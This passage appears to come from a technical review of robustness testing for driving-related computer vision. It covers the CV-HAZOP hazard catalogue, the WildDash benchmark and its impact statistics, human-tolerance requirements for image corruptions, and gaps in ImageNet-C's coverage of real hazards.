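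In a longer version of the study from 2017, the researchers checked whether the differences could be due to chance. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. For each image pair, they took the difference between the errors in two kinds of region. They ranked these differences by size, ignoring the sign, then put the signs back and added up the ranks. If the two kinds of region are equally hard, the positive and negative ranks should roughly cancel out. For N differences, the sum W has a standard deviation of

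σ = √[N(N + 1)(2N + 1) / 6]

and the result is significant at the 5% level if z = W/σ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With ten image pairs, for example, σ is 19.6, so W would have to be at least 39 out of a possible 55.

Across all algorithms combined, the outlined areas and the boxes around them were both significantly harder than the whole image and random boxes. The outlined areas were also harder than the boxes around them. Random boxes did not differ significantly from the whole image, so the small size of the regions cannot explain the result.

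The exception was SCAA, one of the newer algorithms. Its errors followed the same pattern and nearly doubled in the outlined areas of Middlebury 2014, but the effect was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the hazards in the catalogue are hard for stereo algorithms in general. But it doesn't show that a HAZOP finds them any better than experienced researchers would without one, because nobody marked difficult areas without the checklist for comparison. Most of the hazards found were also fairly obvious, such as overexposure, underexposure, occlusion and surfaces without texture. The more original product of the analysis is the list of 213 relevant hazards missing from KITTI, which the experiment therefore could not test on that dataset.

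In a follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) improved the checklist, surveyed 28 stereo datasets from two decades and compared five of them in detail. Images that contained hazards again tended to be harder for the nine algorithms tested. Even small sets of challenging images were enough for a meaningful evaluation, which gives some support to the hope that a few well-chosen test kilometres could replace many.

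### WildDash: photographs of the hazards

For WildDash, Zendel and colleagues applied the catalogue to segmenting street scenes. They removed most hazards that unfold over time, since the model processes only one image at a time, and rewrote the rest for the new task. Some of their ten hazard groups have little to do with image quality. "Coverage" means snow, leaves or unusual markings on the road, "hood" means the car's own bonnet is in view, and "variations" means unusual vehicles or clothing.

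The team searched dashcam videos on YouTube for images with these hazards. They rated each image by eye as "none", "low" or "high" for every group. "High" means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes the appearance of people or vehicles. The first benchmark had only 141 ordinary images for all ten groups. Murschitz (2018) reports more than 15 images per hazard and severity level in *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*.

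*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presents a much larger second version, WildDash 2. It has 5,032 images selected from videos from over 150 countries. Anyone may train on 4,256 of them. The other 776 form the benchmark, and their correct answers stay secret.

Even with a catalogue to guide the search for images, some hazards remained rare. The public videos contained no frames with strong lens distortion. Few images were left for the "particles" group (rain, snow or fog in the air), because rain is often invisible in a still image or covers the windscreen, which puts it in a different group.

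Zendel and colleagues trained one image classifier for each hazard group to speed up the search for interesting images. For six of the ten groups, this cut the work by a factor of about ten. They also suggest that such classifiers could warn a driving system when its camera is unreliable, but the prototypes are far from ready for that. The overexposure classifier labelled 27 of 90 strongly overexposed images as having no overexposure.

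### Images a model should refuse

WildDash also contains negative test cases, on which the model should decline to answer. The first version had fifteen, including an upside-down street, a picture with inverted colours, a white wall, an aquarium and a road scene made of toys. WildDash 2 has 144, nearly a fifth of the benchmark.

They are included because ordinary scoring has a flaw: it always favors guessing. A model that guesses in a confusing part of the picture may be right, while one that marks it as unknown is certain to lose points. On the road, however, a system that reports that it can't see is much safer than one that wrongly reports a free lane.

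WildDash scores negative cases quite leniently. For each pixel of the upside-down street, it accepts either "void" or the correct class of whatever the pixel shows. It counts other answers as errors, such as "sky" for the road that is now at the top of the picture. The network in the 2018 study made this mistake because it had partly learned to label things by where they usually are.

Scores on ordinary images can hide this weakness. Two of the 2018 networks shared a design, but one was trained on about six times as many Mapillary images as the other. They scored 29.8 and 27.4 on ordinary WildDash images, but 27.4 and 12.9 on the negative cases. The negative-case scores are rough because they come from only fifteen images, and a car is unlikely to encounter some of the subjects, such as an aquarium. The benchmark also includes images of more realistic dangers, such as a blocked camera or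 a garbled video signal.

### How WildDash calculates the impact of a hazard

To measure the effect of a hazard, WildDash compares a model's scores on the images with the three severity ratings:

impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1

Suppose a model has an mIoU of 40 on images without the hazard, 36 on images with a low rating and 28 on those with a high rating. The smaller of 36 and 28 is 28, and the larger of 40 and 36 is 40. The impact is 28/40 − 1 = −0.30, a loss of 30%. The "low" score appears in both places because these images are borderline cases. (In the 2018 paper, "none" and "high" have swapped places in the formula, but the published results fit the version above.)

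Unlike most benchmarks, WildDash scores each image separately and then averages the scores. This suits validation, since each image is a test that the model can pass or fail.

The formula can never give a positive result, because the smaller of "low" and "high" is at most "low", and the larger of "none" and "low" is at least "low". It gives zero only if the scores stay level or rise from "none" to "low" to "high". In the 2018 results, the strongest network did better on "high" images than on "none" images for two of the ten hazards, but the formula still gave losses of 8% and 5%.

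Random variation will therefore look like harm. For example, a hazard might have no effect, while its three scores vary independently around 30, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The larger of two such scores is on average 2/√π = 1.13 points above 30, and the smaller is the same distance below. The formula then gives an average loss of about 7%. The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption, but an impact of about 5% clearly deserves little trust.

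The table shows the losses for the three models in WildDash's summary leaderboard, as a percentage of panoptic quality, and how many WildDash 2 images are rated "high".

| Hazard | Share of images with "high" rating | seamseg_rvcsubset | seamseg_mvd_ps | EffPS_b1bs4_RVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 4.1% | 39 | 39 | 33 |
| Particles | 1.9% | 22 | 42 | 29 |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 24 | 28 | 20 |
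| Coverage | 10.6% | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Blur | 6.0% | 21 | 19 | 9 |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Variations | 0.5% | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Hood | 18.9% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 41.0% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Distortion | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All three models lose at least a third of their score when the windscreen interferes with the image, which gives engineers a reason to check the wipers, the camera's position and reflections from the dashboard. The fifteen standard corruptions do not measure performance on snow-covered lane markings or unusual vehicles.

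A model that loses little from hazards can still perform worse overall. EffPS_b1bs4_RVC loses less than the other two from six of the ten hazards, but its overall panoptic quality is only 28.2, against 32.4 and 32.1.

The two seamseg models also suggest how imprecise the losses are. According to WildDash's *Algorithm Details*, Zendel trained the first as a baseline on Mapillary Vistas, using a design from 2019. The second has a similar name and nearly the same overall score, so it is probably a closely related model. Yet one loses 22% from particles and the other 42%. If the benchmark has the same share of "high" ratings as the whole dataset, only about a dozen of its ordinary images have many particles. The whole of WildDash 2 has only about five images with strong distortion, so the zeros in the last row don't show that distortion is harmless.

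### Is it the hazard or the street?

WildDash presents a hazard's impact as the loss in performance compared with a similar image without the hazard, but that similar image does not exist. The photographs with and without a hazard also differ in street, camera and often country, and any of these differences could affect the score.

In the 2018 study, the strongest network's scores ranged from 19.6 to 36.6 across different kinds of places and road layouts, and it scored poorly on tunnels. Zendel and colleagues attribute this to the poor light, the uniform walls and the small number of tunnels in the training images. If many of the dark images in WildDash show tunnels, the measured impact of underexposure also includes the effects of the walls and the shortage of training images.

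Hazards also tend to occur together. Raindrops on a windscreen usually come with falling rain, a wet road and a grey sky. An image with no rating for one hazard can easily have several others, since about half of the WildDash 2 images have some blur and three quarters have some occlusion.

Corruption suites use clean pictures as controls. The stereo experiment also had a reasonable control, since the outlined areas and the random boxes came from the same pictures. WildDash lacks such a control, but it contains real hazards from all over the world.

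WildDash 2 added a significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test, which suits this comparison because it doesn't need matched pairs of images. The test in effect pairs every image that has the hazard with every image that doesn't, and counts how often the image with the hazard has the lower score. If the hazard makes no difference, this should happen in about half of the pairs. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one.

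The researchers tested two networks. The first, mvd100, was trained on Mapillary Vistas. They created the second, mix150, by training mvd100 further on an equal mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2 images.

| Hazard | Loss, mvd100 (%) | p-value | Loss, mix150 (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 46.6 | 0.0002 | 21.0 | 0.0008 |
| Particles | 30.0 | 0.0007 | 14.8 | 0.0595 |
| Windscreen | 28.7 | 0.0015 | 26.3 | 0.0028 |
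| Underexposure | 28.4 | 0.0003 | 11.0 | 0.0057 |
| Blur | 22.6 | 0.0028 | 15.5 | 0.0588 |
| Overexposure | 15.7 | 0.0060 | 6.7 | 0.0595 |
| Variations | 12.3 | 0.1502 | 6.1 | 0.1115 |
| Hood | 8.8 | 0.0694 | 6.3 | 0.0191 |
| Occlusion | 3.3 | 0.0202 | 2.6 | 0.1165 |
| Distortion | 0.0 | 0.0967 | 0.0 | 0.0914 |

At the 5% level, seven of the ten hazards are significant for mvd100 and four for mix150. (Zendel and colleagues also count the hood as significant for mvd100, but its p-value is 0.0694.) This threshold is too lenient for ten tests. Even if no hazard had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The simplest correction, dividing the threshold by ten, leaves five significant hazards for mvd100 and two for mix150. Only coverage and the windscreen are significant for both networks.

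For those two hazards, chance in the selection of images is a poor explanation for the loss, but the test does not show whether the hazard caused it. If the dark images mostly showed tunnels, and tunnels were hard only because of their walls, the p-value for underexposure could still be very small.

The p-values also don't measure how accurate the percentages are. The baseline that Zendel trained for the leaderboard has the same design as mvd100 and nearly the same training data, but it loses 23% from coverage, while mvd100 loses 46.6%. Some of this gap may come from differences in training or scoring. Even so, anyone using the figure as a forecast would need a margin of error, which the leaderboard doesn't provide.

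The extra training cut the loss from coverage by more than half and the loss from underexposure by even more, but it hardly changed the loss from the windscreen. Perhaps a network can learn to deal with unusual roads and poor light but cannot learn to recover what a smeared windscreen hides. However, the extra images also came from new countries and cameras, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others.

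Better controls may already exist in the original videos. For the first WildDash, Zendel and colleagues chose only videos with some frames before and after the hazardous situation, because they wanted to extend the dataset to moving scenes later. A frame from just before the sun comes into view shows almost the same street through the same camera. Labelling both frames would double the work, but the difference between a model's scores on them would be much closer to the effect of the sun alone.

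## The case for choosing corruptions from a hazard list

Corruption programs already supply the matched pictures that WildDash lacks, but ImageNet-C offers no safety argument for which corruptions to apply or how strong to make them. Hu and colleagues try to justify these choices using CV-HAZOP and experiments with people. None of the 13 models they tested met the resulting requirements.

### Matching a corruption to a hazard

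An analyst finds a corruption's place in the catalogue by identifying its location, the parameter it changes there and the guideword that describes the change. Defocus blur, for example, gives the camera (the "observer" in CV-HAZOP) less focus than it should have, which corresponds to entry 1018.

Hu and colleagues started with 50 image alterations from ImageNet-C and the software library Albumentations. They judged 45 of them safety-related. Of these, 31 can be varied continuously in strength, whereas turning a picture grey, for example, cannot. Where several matched the same catalogue entry, they kept only one. That left eight: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, frost, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression, colour jitter (random changes to brightness, contrast and colour) and a shift of the red, green and blue channels.

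The catalogue ruled out only five of the 50. The rule of one corruption per entry removed the most, and that rule is questionable. The project's online list, *Transformations Collection*, puts frost, snow, fog and frosted-glass blur under the texture of the medium, so frost stands in for the other three, but a model that copes with frost may still fail in fog. The list also contains an artificial sun flare, which would have suited the pedestrian in front of the low sun, but it is not among the eight.

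Hu and colleagues also started with existing corruption programs and looked for matching entries in the catalogue. They considered 954 of the 1,470 entries relevant, but their test could not include a hazard that nobody had written a program for. In *What to Check*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) treated the selection of corruptions as a separate problem. On a poster from the same year, Hu and colleagues outline an automatic method that starts with a written description of a hazardous situation, such as frost on the windscreen, and looks for a program with a matching description. This method still can't cover hazards that have no program.

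### Measuring the visual change

The settings of a corruption program don't reliably predict its effect on an image. The same increase in brightness can wash out a light photograph and make a dark one clearer. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how much the picture changes for a human viewer.

Their main tool is visual information fidelity (VIF), which uses statistical models of natural scenes and of human vision. It estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the altered picture, as a share of what they could extract from the original. A VIF of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a value above 1 means that the alteration improved the picture. The visual change between an original x and its altered version x′ is

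Δv(x, x′) = 0, if people can't see the change or if VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

To decide whether a change is visible, the researchers use another measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, which is infinite for invisible changes.

The poster illustrates Δv values using frost. At 0.005 the picture has hardly changed, at 0.71 people can still recognise the object, and at 0.96 they can't. A picture can therefore lose most of its information by this measure and remain recognisable.

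VIF suits changes that locally resemble a weaker signal with added noise, such as blur, noise, and shifts in contrast or colour. It doesn't suit lens distortion or other changes that move objects within the image. It also gives one number for the whole image, which is a problem for driving. If a smear on the windscreen hid only a pedestrian, Δv would be small because most of the scene would be intact.

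### How much change people tolerate

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern shown between pictures limited further processing in the brain, so that the comparison with a neural network would be fairer. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

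For each of the eight corruptions, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures and their originals, giving 80,000 answers. The researchers grouped the altered pictures into intervals of Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals, which marks the end of the human-tolerated range. They estimated one limit for accuracy and another for consistency, which means giving the altered picture the same answer as the original.

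| Corruption | Limit for accuracy (Δv) | Limit for consistency (Δv) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour channel shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

ImageNet-C's severity levels poorly match the ranges of corruption that people tolerate. For Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, the levels cover a narrower range, so the benchmark omits some changes that a model ought to handle. For brightness, they cover a wider range, so a model can lose points on images that people also struggle with.

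Some of the limits look unreliable. The consistency limit for contrast is 0.28 on ImageNet photographs but 0.86 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. It would be odd if people tolerated three times as much change in a picture that is already hard to make out. For JPEG compression the order is reversed, with a limit of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on ImageNet.

Hu and colleagues checked how stable their results were by taking two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found that the fitted performance curves agreed with the curve for the full data. This is a lenient check, because both subsets come from the full data and have at least a fifth of its pictures in common.

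The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose people recognise 95% of the originals. Their accuracy would have to drop to about 90% to count as significantly worse with 100 answers in an interval, but only to about 94% with 1,000. A smaller experiment would therefore make people look more tolerant and make the test harder for the models.

A driver also has much longer than 200 milliseconds to look, and sees the scene move. The experiment is probably a fair comparison for a network that classifies single images, but it may underestimate what a person can make out on the road.

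### The two requirements

The researchers turn each limit into a requirement. Write m for a model's accuracy, and s for its consistency, the share of altered pictures that get the same answer as their originals. With t_c and t_p for the human limits on accuracy and consistency, the requirements are

Correctness-preservation: m(pictures with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(originals)

Prediction-preservation: s(pictures with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(pictures with Δv ≤ ε)

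where ε is a very small change. For frost, a model's accuracy should not decrease as long as Δv is at most 0.84, and its consistency should not decrease as long as Δv is at most 0.91.

Prediction-preservation needs no correct labels, so a manufacturer could check it on any pictures its cars have recorded. But a model could pass by repeating its mistakes, so Hu and colleagues want both requirements.

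Correctness-preservation doesn't guarantee good performance either. In the paper's worked example, ResNet-50 correctly classifies one of three original photographs and two of their six brightened versions. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it meets the correctness-preservation requirement. It fails prediction-preservation because it keeps its answer for all three mildly brightened photographs but for only five of the six overall.

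### Why all 13 models failed

Hu and colleagues tested the models on repeated random batches of pictures. They calculated how much accuracy each model lost, Δm = m(originals) − m(altered pictures), and the standard deviation σ of that loss. A model meets correctness-preservation with 95% confidence if

Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points, with a σ of 0.61 points. The left side is 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, so the model failed. To pass with that σ, it would have to score a full point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, but it already gets 99.5% of the clean ones right, so it can gain only half a point. A perfect score on the noisy pictures would also make σ smaller, but probably not small enough. The failure of all 13 models is therefore weak evidence of a serious gap, at least for the models trained on ImageNet, which lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 points.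 The CIFAR-10 models lost more, up to 8 points under contrast changes.

Accuracy is so high because the models only have to tell cars from everything else. High accuracy can hide the same kind of failure seen in the model that labels every pixel "road". The study's benchmark scores cover all the images in each suite, and only about one ImageNet picture in a hundred shows a car, so a model that never reported a car would score about 99%. In CIFAR-10, where one picture in ten shows a car, it would score 90%. Differences of a few tenths of a point near 99% are a poor basis for choosing a model, and the study doesn't report how many cars each model missed.

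The researchers also argue that their method reveals weaknesses that the benchmarks miss, because some models change rank. Their best example is JPEG compression on CIFAR-10. The model RLAT ranks first of seven on the standard corrupted set, with 99.1% accuracy, but ties for fifth, with 94.4%, on the range of compression that people tolerate. The standard set covers a narrower range, so it does seem to have missed a real weakness here.

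The ImageNet results are less convincing. Under Gaussian noise, ranking the six models by accuracy within the human-tolerated range gives the same order as ImageNet-C. Two models change places under the new score only because it subtracts each model's accuracy on clean pictures, much as relative mCE does.

One of these six, resnext101_a+d, keeps 99.7% of its answers, more than any of the other five. Hu and colleagues also conclude that it is accurate but inconsistent, because it drops from first place to fifth on prediction-preservation. It ranks low because it was even steadier on barely altered pictures, which gave it a target of 99.8%, compared with 99.6% for the others.

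Another of their examples may rest on a mix-up in the results table. Under JPEG compression, RLATAugMixNoJSD, a relative of RLAT, ranks second for accuracy and last for consistency. But RLAT's figures in the same table conflict. It gets 99.3% of the original pictures right and keeps 97.7% of its answers after compression. Accuracy and consistency are measured over the same range here, so RLAT should get at least 97.0% of the compressed pictures right, but the table lists 94.4%. Swapping the two models' consistency figures removes most of the conflict and moves RLATAugMixNoJSD from last to first for consistency.

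Basing the requirements on human tolerance is still a sensible answer to a real problem with corruption suites. It is unreasonable to blame a model for missing an object that the damage has erased, or to excuse it for missing one that anybody can see. But human tolerance doesn't measure how often a condition occurs. Hu and colleagues sample the strength of each corruption evenly, and they acknowledge that heavy snow matters less to a car in the tropics. The requirements also apply only up to the point where human vision starts to decline. A driver who can't see the road can slow down or clean the windscreen, and an automated car needs some equivalent, which a recognition test doesn't cover.

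### Testing the whole range of change

Follow-up work from the same group drops the cut-off. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 21 models and 7,718 people on 14 corruptions. The task was also harder, with 16 classes instead of two. The researchers plot accuracy against Δv, fit a smooth curve s(v) that can only fall, and take the area under it:

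R = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv

This is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change counts equally. To compare a model with people, they measure how far the human curve s_h lies above the model's curve s_m, and ignore the stretches where the model is ahead:

HMRI = 1 − ∫₀¹ max(0, s_h(v) − s_m(v)) dv / ∫₀¹ s_h(v) dv

HMRI stands for human-relative model robustness index. If people average 80% over the whole range and their lead over the model averages 16 points, the index is 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the model is at least as good as people at every degree of change.

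Shen and colleagues also divided the Δv scale into 40 equal intervals and counted how many contained at least 20 ImageNet-C pictures. By this measure, ImageNet-C covers 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for frost and Gaussian noise, and 33% for motion blur and glass blur. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no pictures with a Δv below 0.5. This lack of mild noise affects the ranking of some models. SIN, a network trained on pictures repainted in other styles, beats its variant SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but loses to it when milder noise is included.

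Whether that makes the new ranking better depends on the use. Counting every degree of change equally is tidier than using five arbitrary levels, but nobody has shown that mild and severe image noise are equally common on roads. If the frequencies are available, the method can use other weights, such as a higher weight on heavy snow for a car in the Arctic.

No model matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv passed about 0.85, where human accuracy was falling quickly. A model gains little credit for this under a requirement that stops near the human limit, although seeing better than a driver in very poor conditions would be useful in a car.

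People's responses didn't differ much among four kinds of noise, or among five kinds of blur. Researchers can therefore reuse human results within each group and avoid most of the work of a new experiment. They can't do this with model results, because under heavy damage models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although human performance hardly differed between the two. This difference is also a reason to doubt the earlier rule of testing one corruption per catalogue entry.

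Additional training brought models closer to people. After a standard ResNet-50 trained on about 12,000 pictures spanning the new range, its index rose from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur. But the training used the same kinds of corruption as the test, which ImageNet-C's rules forbid.

The study refines how to set the strength of a corruption, but not how to choose which corruptions to test. Shen and colleagues picked their 14 corruptions because these are commonly used, without consulting a hazard list.

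### From single labels to objects on the road

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the requirements from classification to object detection by splitting the task into finding an object and naming it:

precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification, given the localisation

If a detector's precision is 0.90 for localisation and 0.80 for classification, its overall precision is 0.72. The researchers prove that a model that meets the requirement for each part also meets the requirement for the whole, but a model can meet the overall requirement while failing one of the parts. If localisation dropped to 0.85 and classification rose to 0.85, overall precision would still be just above 0.72, and the better classification would hide the worse localisation.

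In one comparison, two detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, for finding people in PASCAL VOC photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. An engineer could use these scores to decide whether to improve localisation or classification, or to choose the detector less likely to overlook someone.

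Splitting the task also lets researchers reuse human results for localisation and classification when they move on to segmenting individual objects, which cuts experiment time by a third. However, according to the project's page *Human Experiment*, the human data cover only artificial frost and brightness changes, so the link to the hazard catalogue is still very weak for detection.

Recent work has focused on how to choose hazards. The position paper *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes deriving robustness requirements from a list of things that degrade a camera's image and an analysis of the situations the system may meet. This is meant to avoid writing a separate requirement for every possible combination.

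Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, departs further from the 2022 method, which he helped to develop, by applying guidewords to the road environment instead of the vision system. Combining "exploding" with "manhole", for example, gives an exploding manhole, an event that has been recorded on video. He then searches public recordings from dashcams, phones and roadside cameras for real examples, and adds any new hazards he finds there. The catalogue has more than 300 hazardous conditions and over a thousand recordings.

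Using real recordings avoids the need to simulate hazards in software and lets the catalogue include flooded roads and detaching trailers, which no image corruption resembles. But like the WildDash photographs, the recordings have no clean counterparts. They also can't show how often hazards occur, because people tend to upload videos of unusual events.

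## Which hazards the corruptions reach and which they miss

Flooded roads and detaching trailers are obvious gaps in a corruption suite, but a few striking examples don't show how large the gap is. Looking for each of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions in the hazard catalogue is a fairer check. Most of them imitate a problem in the air or inside the camera, and very few involve the objects in the scene.

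### Where the fifteen corruptions belong

The table gives each corruption a location in CV-HAZOP and the closest entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. This is an original classification, not one published by Zendel, Hu or their colleagues, and several of the matches are debatable. A dash means that the placement rests on the location alone, not that the catalogue has no suitable entry. (Hu and colleagues did match JPEG compression to one.)

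| Corruption | Location | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Electronics | 1154: higher sensor resolution brings more noise |
| Shot noise | Electronics | 1124: short exposure leaves less time for averaging |
| Impulse noise | Electronics | – |
| Defocus blur | Optics and mechanics | 1018: shallow focus smooths edges |
| Frosted-glass blur | Single objects | 503: glass distorts what is behind it |
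| Motion blur | Optics and mechanics | 904: camera moves faster than expected |
| Zoom blur | Single objects | 341: object grows or shrinks during exposure |
| Snow | Medium | 244: large particles look like objects |
| Frost | Optics and mechanics | 917: dirt on the lens creates a pattern |
| Fog | Medium | 254: tiny particles scatter the light |
| Brightness | Light sources | 125: light source is too strong |
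| Contrast | Medium | 183: thick medium reduces contrast |
| Elastic transformation | Optics and mechanics | 991: part of a lens has the wrong shape |
| Pixelation | Electronics | 1153: all light ends up in one pixel (extreme case) |
| JPEG compression | Electronics | – |

Comparing these placements with the length of the catalogue shows how uneven they are.

| Location | Rows in the checklist | Corruptions |
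|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 178 | 1 |
| Medium | 97 | 3 |
| Single objects | 261 | 2 |
| Groups of objects | 235 | 0 |
| Optics and mechanics | 348 | 4 |
| Electronics and algorithm | 351 | 5, all in electronics |

Nine of the fifteen corruptions belong to the camera. None belongs to groups of objects, although 235 rows concern how objects hide, shade and reflect one another. The two corruptions placed under single objects may not belong there. Frosted-glass blur alters the picture as if the camera were behind a pane, and Hu and colleagues put it under the medium. Zoom blur usually happens because the camera is moving quickly towards something, so it could count as a camera hazard. If both were moved, no corruption would fall under the object locations, which hold 496 rows, a third of the checklist.

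No corruption covers the hazards at the algorithm location, but this gap is easier to justify because those hazards include incomplete models of the world, which altering an image cannot imitate.

The corruptions also miss hazards at the crowded locations. None of the fifteen simulates underexposure, for example, because the brightness corruption only makes pictures lighter. For the electronics, the catalogue lists several frames superimposed in one image (1125), an image that is partly black (1127) and a rolling shutter (1135), which exposes different parts of the picture at different moments. The suite includes none of these, although a short program could imitate most of them.

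Adding the missed hazards would probably change the results. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, tested an object detector on 5,000 everyday photographs with three families of image damage. One family has 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, and another has 16 that imitate hardware and processing failures, such as a damaged focus motor, faulty white balance or corrupted memory. The simulated failures produced error patterns, some of them abrupt, that the usual corruptions represent poorly.

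### Why 954 relevant rows are not 954 hazards covered

Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 rows (65%) as relevant to their method. In their annotated copy of the checklist, yellow marks rows that are not safety-related image transformations, and blue marks rows that do not suit their approach. The rows they dropped mostly concern the algorithm, the number of cameras and the timing of events. The rows they kept describe things that could in principle appear as changes to an image, whether or not programs for them exist, so the 65% does not measure how much of the catalogue image corruptions cover.

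Rows are also a poor unit for counting hazards, because one hazard can take up several. A camera with a shallower focus than expected has five rows (1015 to 1019), one for each consequence or risk: incomplete recognition, blurred areas that look empty, badly placed edges, smoother edges and lower contrast. A single defocus program touches all five, so counting by rows would give it five times the coverage of a program for a hazard with one row.

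The same looseness probably explains why there are 1,470 rows here but only 947 entries in the original study. Some rows are marked "MISSING", including five for light sources, and others are repeats. Rows 632 to 635, for example, only copy the description in row 631.

Cross-references are far more common. Of the 97 rows on the medium, 34 refer to another row instead of describing a risk, including 11 of the 13 rows on how a medium changes the polarisation or coherence of light. If the whole list had the same proportion of cross-references, about 955 rows would remain, which is close to 947. One location is a small sample and the near match is partly luck, but repetition on this scale could account for the difference. Hu's figure of 954 is also close to 947, but this is a coincidence because the two figures come from different selections.

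### Hazards that depend on the scene

A corruption program computes a new picture from very little:

x′ = g(x, s, r)

Here x is the clean picture, s is the severity level and r is a set of random numbers, such as those that place the snowflakes. The program has no information about which surfaces are shiny, how far away anything is or where the light comes from. It doesn't need this information to simulate sensor noise, which affects a wall and a pedestrian in much the same way, but it does for many hazards at the object locations.

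Mirror images are the clearest case. In entry 688, reflections create several copies of one object, and the algorithm counts too many objects. In entry 709, the mirror is so far from the real object that nothing in the picture connects the two, and the system reports the mirror image as a real object.

A program could crudely imitate a pedestrian's reflection on a wet road by cutting out the person, flipping the cut-out and blending it into the road below the feet. This is because the reflection of a person standing upright on flat ground looks roughly like a flipped copy. It requires knowing which pixels show the person, where the feet touch the ground, and which parts of the road are wet and smooth. The Cityscapes labels supply only the first. Reflections in a shop window are harder to imitate, because the window may reflect a car outside the picture, and no program can recover that car's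 appearance from the photograph alone.

A vision system may fail to recognise what is behind a transparent object (entry 503), or it may not notice the object itself (entry 502). Frosted-glass blur tests something like the first problem. The second is the dangerous one for a robot approaching a glass door, and a filter over the whole picture can't create it because the picture has no door in it. To add one, a program would need the pane's shape, position, refraction and reflections. It would also need a new label for the pixels the pane covers, so the suite could no longer simply reuse its old labels.

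Repeated textures mainly disturb stereo vision. For two cameras a distance B apart with focal length f (in pixels), a point that shifts by d pixels between the two pictures is at a distance of

Z = f · B / d

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, B is 0.3 metres and a railing is 15 metres away. Each post should shift by 20 pixels. If the posts are 8 pixels apart in the picture, the algorithm may match a post to its neighbour and measure a shift of 12 or 28 pixels. The railing then appears 25 or 10.7 metres away. Entries 458 and 585 describe this kind of mismatch. A program that added such a pattern would have to find a suitable surface, fit the pattern to its shape and perspective, and draw it consistently in both pictures. Blurring or brightening an existing railing doesn't test the same thing.

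A shadow can also look like an object, especially when the algorithm can't relate it to a light source (entry 16). With the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow 9.6 metres long. Drawing this shadow onto a photograph requires the direction of the light and the three-dimensional shape of both the person and the ground. The program would also have to remove the shadows already in the photograph, or they would point the wrong way. Some shadows come from objects outside the picture (entry 670). The system can also make the reverse error and mistake a very dark object for a shadow (entry 476), which is probably worse for a car.

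A realistic simulation of flicker has to account for time as well as space. Suppose a street lamp flickers 100 times a second and a camera takes 30 very short exposures a second. The lamp completes three and a third cycles between frames, so each frame catches it a third of a cycle further on, and its brightness repeats every three frames. Entry 129 covers this lack of synchronisation. If the exposure lasted exactly a hundredth of a second, every frame would collect one full cycle and the flicker would disappear. The simulation therefore needs the lamp's frequency, the exposure time, the frame rate and the area that the lamp lights up. Random changes to the brightness of single images don't reproduce this pattern over time and space.

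Becker and colleagues list flicker as one of twelve kinds of temporal damage, along with dropped frames and a camera that keeps readjusting its focus. They mostly leave these for future work, and their experiments treat each frame separately. The sequences in ImageNet-P change too gradually to simulate a flickering lamp.

### How much three-dimensional corruptions help

Knowing the scene's shape would remove some of these obstacles. *3D Common Corruptions* (2022) is a set of 20 corruptions. According to Becker and colleagues, it uses scene geometry as well as operations on the flat image.

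Geometry improves the simulation of hazards that the older suites already reach. A program that has the distance to each pixel can make fog hide a distant lorry more than a nearby cyclist, as in entry 194. It can also keep the foreground sharp while the background goes out of focus, and blur nearby objects more than distant ones when the camera moves sideways. The standard fog and blur programs do not use measured distances.

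A program that has the shape of a scene can also add some shadows, by placing a new lamp in the scene and working out which surfaces its light doesn't reach. However, a depth value for each pixel may not be enough for this, because it covers only the surfaces that face the camera, and hidden surfaces such as the back of a parked van also affect shadows.

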